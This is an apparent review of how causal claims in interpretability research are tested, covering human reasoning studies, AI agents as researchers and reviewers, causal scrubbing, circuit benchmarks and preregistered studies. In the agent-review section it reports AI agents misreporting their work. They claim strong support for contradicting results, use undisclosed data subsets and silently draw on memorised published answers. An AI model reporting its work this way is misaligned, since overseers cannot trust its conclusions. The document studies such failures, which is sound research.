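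Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analyzed 417 results from 12 meetings in three molecular biology laboratories. More than half (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions. At first, the scientists blamed the method (a wrong incubation temperature, for example) for 196 of these and offered theoretical explanations for the other 27 (12%). They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 recurred. They gave theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84 (61%).

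The two analyses do not fully agree, since Dunbar reports that the biologists made little attempt to explain unexpected results away. The analyses cover different sets of meetings and classify the discussions differently, so it is unclear how readily these biologists dismissed unexpected results. Both found, however, that the biologists scrutinized expected results much less. Fugelsang and colleagues found that expected results typically led straight to the next planned experiment.

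The scientists had good reason to suspect their methods, because experiments in their field often go wrong. But a faulty method can also produce the expected result, and then nobody looks for the fault. If interpretability researchers behave the same way, they will check their code when an ablation has no effect, but not when it removes the behavior they hoped to explain. They could then miss an error like the one in the program that ablated the wrong part of GPT-2 small.

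Repeating an experiment also provides weaker evidence in interpretability than in biology. A surprising result that recurs in a laboratory is less likely to be an accident of one day's work. A network gives the same output for the same input, so rerunning code that has a bug will produce the same wrong result. To learn anything from a repetition, the researcher has to change something, such as the prompts, or have somebody else write the code.

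Fugelsang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 32 students. It comes closer to the missing study of interpretability researchers because it varied the evidence for one kind of claim. The students judged whether a red pill caused happiness. For some claims, the pill was described as having a plausible mechanism, such as keeping more serotonin available in the brain. For others, it was described as acting on bacteria with no direct link to mood, or as having unknown ingredients. The students then saw results for 40 patients, one at a time, and rated the claim from 1 to 5 after every ten. Happiness was more common with the red pill than with a blue one, by 70 percentage points in the strong data and 30 in the weak data.

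The students' ratings were 2.03 points higher with strong data than with weak data when the mechanism was plausible, 1.67 points higher when it was unknown and 1.27 points higher when it was implausible. The same difference in the data therefore affected their ratings more when they had a reason to expect it. By the fortieth patient, this interaction was no longer statistically significant. The students had no training in the subject and no stake in the theory, so the experiment can't show how strongly a researcher's own hypothesis affects the weight they give to an ablation.

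Scientists rarely judge their results alone. In one meeting that Dunbar recorded, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings about HIV, and colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Dunbar did not establish that these changes were improvements, but they show that a published claim can differ considerably from what the experimenter first believed. Experiments on individuals are therefore limited as evidence about papers with several authors.

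### Predicting what an image network will respond to

A feature visualization is an image computed to activate part of a network as strongly as possible. Researchers have argued that such images show what causes the activation better than photographs do. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two that part of the network responds to. The computed image should contain only what activates it.

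Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this idea by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the copy that would activate a given unit of the network more. One square covered the place where blocking the image reduced the unit's activity most, and the other covered the place where blocking it reduced the activity least. Most participants also saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit. The team analyzed answers from 250 online workers, including 50 for each kind of reference image and 50 who saw none.

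Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 60% without reference images and 67% with feature visualizations. They did just as well with other reference images, including ordinary photographs, scoring 66% to 67%. Simply choosing the copy that left the main object visible, without considering the unit, scored 63%. Feature visualizations therefore helped a little, but the study found no evidence that they helped people understand causes better than photographs did.

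The study's first two authors also did the task and scored only 1% to 6% better than the online workers. This is a rare comparison of specialists and laypeople on a causal question about a network. It somewhat supports applying findings about laypeople to researchers, but it includes only two specialists, both of whom had designed the task. Knowing how networks work may also help little in comparing pictures. The specialists might have had a larger advantage in judging whether an ablation had a suitable control.

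Individual answers were not very consistent, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at most 0.40 between pairs of online workers. Accuracy also varied widely between units, and for many it was close to chance. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled the units at random, whereas researchers often publish examples they chose for their clarity.

The experiment has an advantage over most studies of causal judgment because the right answer can be measured in the network. It does not show what persuades people, since participants did not have to accept or reject an explanation. A researcher could find a feature visualization very convincing and still do no better at predicting the effect of covering a patch.

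### Reviewing research with and without the code

Peer reviewers usually judge a claim from the paper. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the two conflicting explanations of networks that multiply permutations both passed peer review. Each turned out to be partly right, so accepting both was not necessarily a mistake. But a reader who found only one of the papers would not have known about the disagreement. Lan and colleagues add that many criticisms and attempted replications appear only in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where later readers may never find them.

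AI agents now produce some of the research that people have to judge. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide themselves which results to trust.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, compared human and AI reviewers of interpretability research. They collected 30 pieces of research, each with its code and data. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten by replicating published studies and ten by investigating open questions, and human researchers had produced the other ten. Three co-authors divided the 30 among themselves and answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the evidence justified the conclusion and whether the code ran. A reviewing agent built on Claude Code used the same checklist and could also run the code.

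The humans found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and 51 that the humans had not reported, even though the humans spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project and tried to reproduce its results. Of the 138 reported failures, the humans found 63% and the agent found 86%.

The agent had one advantage in this comparison. It reviewed each project three times, and an item counted as a failure if it failed in any run, whereas only one person reviewed each project. Some of the 51 extra failures also don't identify a flaw in a causal claim. Much of the disagreement between humans and agent came from a question about redundant code, where the agent objected to repeated blocks that the humans accepted. The humans later rated the quality of the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but its detailed reasons may have helped persuade them.

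Some of the failures were serious. One agent replicating the analysis of the name task proposed a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that the circuit on its own gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. Wang and colleagues' circuit had kept 87%. The agent still wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published result. Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions, although ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. The human reviewer called the justification insufficient, while the reviewing agent identified the comparison with random ablation as contradicting the claim.

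Both of those reports show that a confident conclusion can appear beside a result that contradicts it, and a reader who skips the numbers will miss the contradiction. AI agents wrote both reports, so they are not evidence that human researchers would draw the same conclusions from such numbers. Seven of the 30 projects (23.3%) failed the question about whether the evidence justified the conclusion.

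Reviewers needed the code to find some other errors. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the reported correlation was 0.66, but the reviewing agent got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer did not notice. The human reviewers found 20 failures that the reviewing agent missed. In one of these, a report gave 0.13 as a neuron's average effect across several tasks, but that number came from the translation task alone.

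When Bai and colleagues let the reviewing agent read only the report, or read the code without running it, its agreement with the humans fell from above 80% to about 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from coin tosses. The restricted agents erred mostly by wrongly marking items as failed, so persuasive reports had not misled them. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because nobody can be sure that code runs without running it. No human reviewer worked under the same restrictions, so the study doesn't show how much people miss when they read only the paper.

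A failure to reproduce a result can also be the reviewer's fault. In *RECLAIM*, the best agent reproduced only 41% of machine learning papers whose code, data and trained models were all available. If an agent cannot reproduce an ablation, that is a reason to examine the ablation more closely, but only weak evidence that the original researchers were wrong.

### Published explanations as an answer key

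Researchers can also compare explanations from AI agents with those of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, which received the components of a circuit and had to work out what each one did. The agent could patch activations, inspect attention patterns and use the logit lens. After each round of experiments, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose what to test next. It made about 14 tool calls per component on average. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those in published studies of six circuits.

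The agent's explanations often matched the experts', but a simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered once, did about as well. Agreement with a published explanation is therefore poor evidence of how an agent or a person reached the same conclusion. Two researchers who agree about an attention head, for example, may have relied on different evidence.

Some mismatches came from the published explanations. Researchers had labeled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head" in the name task, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. The team checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is far more often than chance, so the label describes a real tendency, but someone who used it to predict where the head attends most in ordinary text would be wrong more often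 than right.

The agent also had an unfair advantage, since Claude could list the heads of the name circuit and their functions from memory when asked directly. For another task, it could guess a procedure close to the published one without running any experiments. During its analysis, it never mentioned recognizing the name task and usually avoided the published terms, so a reader of its explanations could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit.

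To test whether the agent used its experimental results, the team mixed them with scrambled versions. The agent's accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. So the agent used the evidence, but either it needed very little or its memory filled in the rest. Human experts have read the same papers, so memory could also fill in for evidence if the name circuit were used to test their judgment.

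The team also checked the experts' groups of heads without relying on human judgment. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. The team measured this change for every pair of heads in five circuits and scored each grouping from −1 to 1. The score is high when heads resemble others in their own group more than heads in other groups.

| Who grouped the heads | Range of scores across the five circuits |
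|---|---|
| Random groups | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Human experts | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Agent, average run | −0.13 to 0.07 |

This is one of the few direct measurements of interpretability researchers' published judgments. The researchers' groups were better than random in every circuit and better than the agent's average run, but were not sharply separated. The test may be part of the reason, because swapping the weights of heads in different layers gives each set of weights an unfamiliar input. Two heads could therefore have the same role and still fail to substitute for each other.

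### Agents that test their own hypotheses

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small transformers whose circuits they knew in advance. Each transformer carries out a simple program, such as counting or sorting, so the right explanation of every component follows from the program. Their system, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis about what it does and designs an intervention to test that hypothesis. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent discards it and proposes another, up to three times.

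The table compares HyVE's results with four language models. Human raters scored the planned tests from 0 to 2 for a sample of 17 components.

| Model | Quality of planned tests | Code that ran | Tasks described correctly | Same, without testing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% | 69% |
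| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 25% | 24% |

Among the first three models, all but one of the sampled hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. The difficulties came in later steps, where GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but wrote code that failed almost half the time. Testing raised the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points, so the first, untested hypothesis was often good enough.

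That makes it hard to tell from a correct explanation whether anyone tested it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, which used the same Claude model but could choose its own method. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in the other four. It still described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same share as HyVE, although its explanations of individual components were worse. *Mechanist* (2026), which scores agents that reproduce interpretability papers, therefore checks separately whether causal claims rest on real interventions.

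A circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B was harder to explain from observation. Some of its ten components appeared to favor the right answer, but changing them had little effect. Three human raters judged that HyVE explained eight components correctly with Claude, six with GPT-5.4 and one with Gemini, which often treated activity that correlated with the answer as a cause. Gemini had given the best descriptions of the small circuits, where that mistake may have mattered less. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but a researcher who stops at covariation risks the same mistake.

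Khan and colleagues' human raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for descriptions of components and 0.96 for descriptions of tasks. Lin and Liu's coders reached only 0.26 on the disclosure of assumptions. The two jobs differ in many ways, but one important difference is that Khan and colleagues' raters could compare each explanation with a known answer. People who disagree about a circuit in a real language model may be reading the evidence carefully but have no known answer to check it against.

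Newer agents still find it easier to identify features that accompany a concept than features that produce it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to find the sparse autoencoder features that best represent 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. The agents chose one feature per concept from the 131,072 in a layer of Gemma 2 9B. The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best agent's features scored only 31.5 at steering the model toward the concept, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

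Tan and colleagues report that the agents often misread their measurements, but the design of the test also contributed to the gap. The agents could see only a feature's activations and could not try steering with it before choosing it. Some of the experts' features came from public collections of features for steering. Human researchers with access only to activations might have chosen just as badly.

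## Tests a causal claim should pass before it is accepted

Many of the claims that later failed or had to be narrowed had already passed a causal test. Meng and colleagues had successful edits to support their claim, and ablations had supported both explanations of the networks that multiply permutations. The problems appeared when other researchers ran a different test. Researchers can lower the risk of accepting such a claim by deciding, before the main experiment, which results would make them drop or narrow it.

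### Five steps

| Step | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim and what would refute it | A claim so loose that any result fits it | Little time, but some claims turn out to be untestable |
| Fix the metric and controls | Picking the score or comparison that looks best afterward | The team may commit to a poor metric |
| Test on unseen inputs | Luck in choosing the component, or dependence on a few prompts | More data, which the team can use only once |
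| Test a rival explanation | A second factor that always accompanied the named one | New prompts, and the effort of thinking of a rival |
| Report how far the conclusion moves | A result that depends on one setting | One more run for each alternative setting |

The order of the steps matters because a researcher who sees the test results before choosing a metric can pick one that favors the claim, and the inputs then no longer count as unseen. The fourth step is the hardest to do well because nobody can list every rival explanation. Having to write one down should at least keep researchers from overlooking rivals altogether, although nobody seems to have tested this.

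### An invented claim about one head

Suppose a researcher studies an imaginary language model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads. After "The keys near the doors", the model's logit for "are" is 4.0 higher than its logit for "is". The researcher takes 100 sentences like this and replaces each head's output with its output on the singular version, "The key near the door". Head 11.4 has the largest effect, lowering the logit difference by 1.8. The researcher first claims that head 11.4 makes the model use plural verbs.

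It is unclear what would count against the researcher's original claim, so the researcher rewrites it to say that head 11.4 carries the number of the subject (singular or plural) to the place where the model chooses the verb. An effect below 1.0 on new sentences would refute the new version, as would a large effect when the subject stays the same.

The researcher then fixes the metric as the score of "are" minus the score of "is", and chooses the other 47 heads in layers 10 to 12 as controls. If head 11.4 were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 48 chance of showing the largest effect on new data. The researcher will also test the model on a second task, choosing between "he" and "she", to see whether changing the head does general damage.

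On 200 new sentences with different nouns, the logit difference drops by 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 1.35. The largest drop for a control head is 0.4, and the effect on "he" and "she" is 0.1. The drop of 1.2 is smaller than the original 1.8, as expected, because the researcher picked the largest of 384 effects and some of its size was due to chance.

So far the claim has survived. But in every sentence both nouns were plural or both were singular, so the head might carry the number of the noun nearest the verb. To separate the two explanations, the researcher changes one noun at a time in the sentence that supplies the head's output:

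| Sentence supplying the output | What differs from "The keys near the doors" | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| The key near the door | Both nouns | 1.2 |
| The key near the doors | Subject only | 0.3 |
| The keys near the door | Nearest noun only | 0.9 |

Three-quarters of the effect follows the nearest noun, which refutes the claim as written. The new hypothesis, that the head mainly carries the number of the nearest noun, came from these same results, so it needs a test on new sentences. If it is right, the head should push the model toward "is" in "The keys near the door", where "are" is correct. On 100 more sentences of this form, the researcher inserts the head's output from "The keys near the doors", and the lead of "are" over "is" grows by 0.8. The original claim predicted no change, since the subject is the same in both.

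Finally, the researcher repeats the measurement with a different intervention and different sentences. Replacing the head's output with its average gives an effect of 0.4. In sentences with a long clause between the noun and the verb, the effect is only 0.1. The results support a claim limited to short English sentences with one phrase between subject and verb. In these sentences, head 11.4 carries information about whether the nearest noun is singular or plural, and reversing that signal shifts the log-odds between "are" and "is" by about 0.9. A drop from 4.0 to 3.1 lowers the odds in favor of "are" from about 55 to 1 to about 22 to 1, so the head influences the choice, but the model still favors "are" after the reversal.

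### Causal scrubbing

A claim about several components also has to be right about how they fit together. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, describes a way to test the whole arrangement at once. The researcher draws the claimed procedure as a diagram and states which part of the network carries out each step. A program then swaps activity between inputs wherever the claim implies the swap should make no difference.

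Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. Researchers can test this on the input (5, 6, 7) by replacing A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. They can also take B's activity from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's from any input. If later parts of the network used the exact value of the first number, the swap at A would change the output and count against the hypothesis.

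The program works backward from the output, replacing as many activations as the hypothesis permits with activations from randomly chosen inputs. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable, to test explanations of a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A score of 100% means that the swaps leave the model's loss unchanged, and 0% means that the model does as badly as when the labels are shuffled. The hypothesis that three particular heads pass the relevant information to the output scored 93%. Adding an account of where two of these heads get their information lowered the score to 88%, and adding one for the third head instead lowered it to 84%. With both accounts, the score was 72%. Each added detail permits more swaps, which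 gives the hypothesis more chances to be wrong.

A high score therefore means little unless we know how specific the hypothesis is. If a researcher treats the whole network as a single important part, hardly any swaps are possible and the score will be close to 100%.

The method can also help improve a hypothesis. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simplest hypothesis recovered only 35% of performance. The team then revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to allow information to flow along some additional routes, which raised the score to 86%. Researchers who revise a hypothesis until its score rises should then test it on text they did not use while revising it.

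Some false hypotheses pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. In the invented example, the claim about the subject would have passed as long as both nouns always had the same number. A hypothesis can also score too high if it leaves out components that work against the behavior, such as the negative name movers, because scrambling their activity stops them from suppressing it. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most, which would expose such omissions.

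### Statistical tests on six circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed five statistical tests for a circuit. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: once an experimenter has ablated the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
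- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge with no function. To find out how much a useless edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into a transformer and to four that researchers had discovered. The built-in circuits fitted the criteria well, while the others did much worse:

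| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, in a small model | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Python documentation, in a small model | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Name task, in GPT-2 small | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the circuit for years, about half of the edges could go without any loss of faithfulness. In the name circuit, about 20% could.

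Passing a strict test should also be interpreted with care, because it means only that the data did not reveal a departure from the ideal, and a small dataset is less likely to reveal one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure.

The other two tests are less strict because they compare the circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The name circuit and the circuit for years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary even though they failed all the strict tests.

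In the partial necessity test, researchers check whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but not all passed when they came from the whole model. When researchers used activity from altered prompts as the replacement, ablating all of GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating either of the two circuits found in it. This did not happen when they set activity to zero.

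### Stopping an experiment early

Researchers often run an intervention on a few hundred prompts, look at the result and decide whether to continue. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if they fix the number of prompts in advance, because each additional look gives them another chance to stop when the result happens to look favorable.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July, applies confidence sequences to this problem. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, and there is at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true average. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version adds and subtracts this margin after n runs:

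margin = √(ln(2/dₙ) / 2n), where dₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

The values of dₙ add up to 0.05 over all possible n, so the total risk of error stays at 5% however often the researcher checks the results. After 1,000 runs, the margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 if the number of runs had been fixed in advance.

A second version needs far fewer runs when results vary little. It works like a series of bets against each candidate value for the average, starting with a capital of 1:

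new capital = old capital × (1 + bet × (result − candidate value))

If the candidate value is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So the researcher can rule out any candidate value for which the capital reaches 20. Suppose every run gives 0.97, the candidate value is 0.90 and the bet is 0.5, the largest allowed. Each run multiplies the capital by 1.035, so it passes 20 after 88 runs.

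Asiaee tested parts of the name circuit by copying their activity from normal sentences into corrupted ones and measuring how much of the logit difference returned. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that 13 attention heads recovered at least 90% of the difference, while the simpler method needed 1,875. But the betting method needed only 110 runs to establish the same for three name-mover heads alone. The activity of these three heads already includes the effects of earlier heads, so the test barely distinguished the three-head circuit from the 13-head one.

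Researchers who test many components and pick the best one must also correct for that selection. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the simplest correction divides the 5% false-positive risk by 144, so the capital must reach 2,880 instead of 20. In the example with constant results, that takes 232 runs instead of 88, which is a modest increase.

In 500 simulated experiments for each setting, the betting intervals contained the true value 93% to 100% of the time. Asiaee describes this as at or above the intended level, although 93% would be slightly below the 95% used in the main experiments.

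An average measured precisely under one kind of intervention may not hold under another, so researchers who claim that a compressed network is faithful need to state which kind they used. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a compressed version of it while swapping hidden units between images. The two networks gave the same answer in 98% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%.

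### Networks with a planted mechanism

None of these tests can check a claim against the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, because nobody knows that mechanism. Researchers can instead build a known mechanism into a model and check whether a method finds it. The program Tracr translates a short algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, so the resulting model doesn't resemble a trained network.

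In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow a known algorithm. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component and trained the network to give the right answers, to respond to a swap at an assigned component as the algorithm would, and to ignore swaps at all other components. Without the third requirement, unassigned components also affected the output.

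The collection contains 86 small transformers, including one that performs a simplified version of the name task. Khan and colleagues later built their test of AI agents on it. On 16 of the models, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for discovering circuits by how well each ranked true edges above false ones. ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, did significantly better than all the others except EAP-IG, which averages slopes taken at several points between two inputs.

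Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not work on large ones. But they also found that outputs in the trained networks were unusually insensitive to small changes in activity, perhaps because training had continued until the planted mechanism was perfect. Methods based on slopes may therefore fail here for a reason that does not apply to other networks. Components outside the planted circuits also had effects when the team set their activity to zero, so the planted circuits do not perfectly identify which components matter. Each network performs only one task, so researchers cannot use this collection to test whether a method confuses components specific to one task with those that serve many.

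### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, and 30 + 47 does not. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carried digit and replaces its value in the first sum with its value from the second, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Such predictions are easy to refute. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave the predicted answer 66% of the time when researchers used the best method at the layer where it worked best. Across the tasks, distributed alignment search (DAS) generally did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons.

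Another part of the benchmark tests circuits. A method ranks a model's components or edges by importance, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits built from that ranking at ten sizes, from the top 0.1% to the whole model. Developers submit their rankings to a leaderboard that uses hidden test data. For the name task, the hidden data includes names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

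The leaderboard's ranking depends on how it summarizes these ten measurements. One score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it is higher for circuits that favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so any difference from the full model makes it worse. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1 on CPR and 0 on CMD. Circuits that gave three times the model's logit difference at every size up to half the edges would score about 2.5 on CPR and 1.5 on CMD, so CPR would rank them above circuits that matched the model exactly.

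*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports first place on the leaderboard in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains a ranking of components to preserve the right answer at many circuit sizes. A score of 5.6 is a large advance in finding components that promote the right answer, but a circuit with that score can't be a close copy of the model. Arora and colleagues note that CPR has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because the largest circuit is the whole model.

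In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared their method with Arora and colleagues' published circuits in October. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method did better on CMD and on two other measures: how much of the behavior disappears when an experimenter removes the circuit, and how much of that effect remains after subtracting the damage to other tasks. Each method led on the score closest to its training goal, since Arora and colleagues' method learns to preserve the right answer and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' learns to find sets of components whose removal destroys it. The lead on CMD is more informative because Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not train for it.

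Their method also accounts for backup components by holding some later components at their normal activity during an ablation. In GPT-2 small, the effect measured by ordinary ablation was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When the team held samples of later components fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

Other methods have also beaten some of the original results on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP was best on three tasks in Llama 3.1 and second best on the other two. But as Khan and colleagues note, MIB's circuit scores measure only where a circuit is. A method could therefore rank first on the leaderboard without anyone knowing what any component in the circuit does.

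### Two studies that planned for failure

*What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026) tests whether a model's explanation draws on a hint, in this case a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With the hint, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it.

The study divided its questions into three sets, one for developing methods, one for settling the remaining choices and one for a single final analysis. Before the final analysis, it set three conditions for accepting that an internal direction carries the hint into the explanation. The direction's effect had to differ from zero, a control direction had to reproduce clearly less than half of that effect, and the control's effect could be at most 10% of the effect of changing the hint. All the effects were so small that the third condition excluded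 nothing.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction predicted the hint almost perfectly, and erasing it changed the explanation more than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. For a stricter control, the researchers scrambled the labels showing which option the hint named, then used the same procedure to find another direction. Erasing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of what looked like information about the hint came from how the procedure builds directions.

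The final analysis also showed that one effect did not replicate. Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-1B had a small but significant effect on the second set of questions, but the effect disappeared on the third. A different intervention in that model satisfied the rule, but it changed the model's activity about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random control did, so the size of the change could explain the result. *What Would Falsify It?* reports both the pass and this problem, and leaves the rule unchanged.

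In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how models give up correct answers when a user objects. They preregistered the work, publicly recording six hypotheses, the pass marks and the order of the experiments before collecting data. They then searched eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for a direction that separates giving in from holding firm.

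To pass, a direction had to rank a case of giving in above a case of holding firm at least 70% of the time on questions not used to find it. It also had to beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. As a positive control, the same procedure had to find a direction for whether the user had objected at all, which it did perfectly in every model. A direction for giving in passed in all three models with at least 7 billion parameters, but in none of the smaller ones.

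Aamir and Bin Adil then ablated three directions, including one that had failed. If removing the failed direction had also changed the behavior, the change might have come simply from disturbing the model.

| Model | Validation score | Change in how often the model gave in (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
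| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

The result for Qwen2.5-7B is good evidence that ablating its direction makes the model give in less often, by about a quarter. The negative control is weaker than it looks because the interval for the failed direction includes a drop of 4.8 points, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the successful direction's. The failed direction also came from a smaller model, so the difference in results could be due to model size as well as the quality of the direction. A direction fitted to scrambled labels in Qwen2.5-7B would be a closer control.

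Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's validation score predicts whether ablating it will matter, but they base this on only three models, a small sample for such a rule. They had also planned an ablation in the 14-billion-parameter model, but postponed it when they reached their spending limit.

Preregistration made it hard for the researchers to hide a wrong prediction. They had expected that, in models of every size, objections would lead the model to give up correct answers more often than to correct wrong ones. In the smallest Qwen model, the rate of giving up correct answers was five times the rate of correcting wrong ones, but in the largest it was only 0.7 times. They also withdrew an earlier finding, a large difference between two kinds of objection in Llama-3.2-1B, because it disappeared when they used five wordings of each kind instead of one.

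Seemingly minor settings also changed the results. Running a model with less precise arithmetic changed the verdict on about one exchange in ten. Another setting was whether a model gave in if it withdrew its answer without offering a wrong one. Counting this as giving in reversed the direction of a comparison between two kinds of objection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the reversed result was not statistically significant.

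### Room for exploration

One objection is that such standards would slow exploratory work. Researchers often do not know what to measure until they have looked inside the model, and committing too early may leave them with a bad rule. Aamir and Bin Adil had this problem when they searched single attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B. The best head scored 0.840, above the 0.821 threshold that accounted for testing 784 heads. But their preregistered rule also required that head to score 0.924, because the rule used a formula that fit the data poorly. They recorded a failure and reported alongside it that the head had passed 0.821.

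Researchers can publish a claim as a hypothesis before running every test. The discoverer of head 11.4 could have reported the drop of 1.8 on the first day, along with the sentences used and the tests still to run. A strict design also leaves room for exploration. *What Would Falsify It?* abandoned two methods while working on its development questions, and Aamir and Bin Adil labeled the four models they added later as exploratory. Formal tests can also speed up a search, as causal scrubbing did for induction heads.

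The reply depends on readers noticing the label and on later papers repeating it. Qualifications do get lost. For example, Biderman and colleagues cited results about selective neurons but left out the exception for the last layers. A hypothesis is safer to pass on if the researchers who propose it also state what result would refute it, because the next team then knows which experiment to run.
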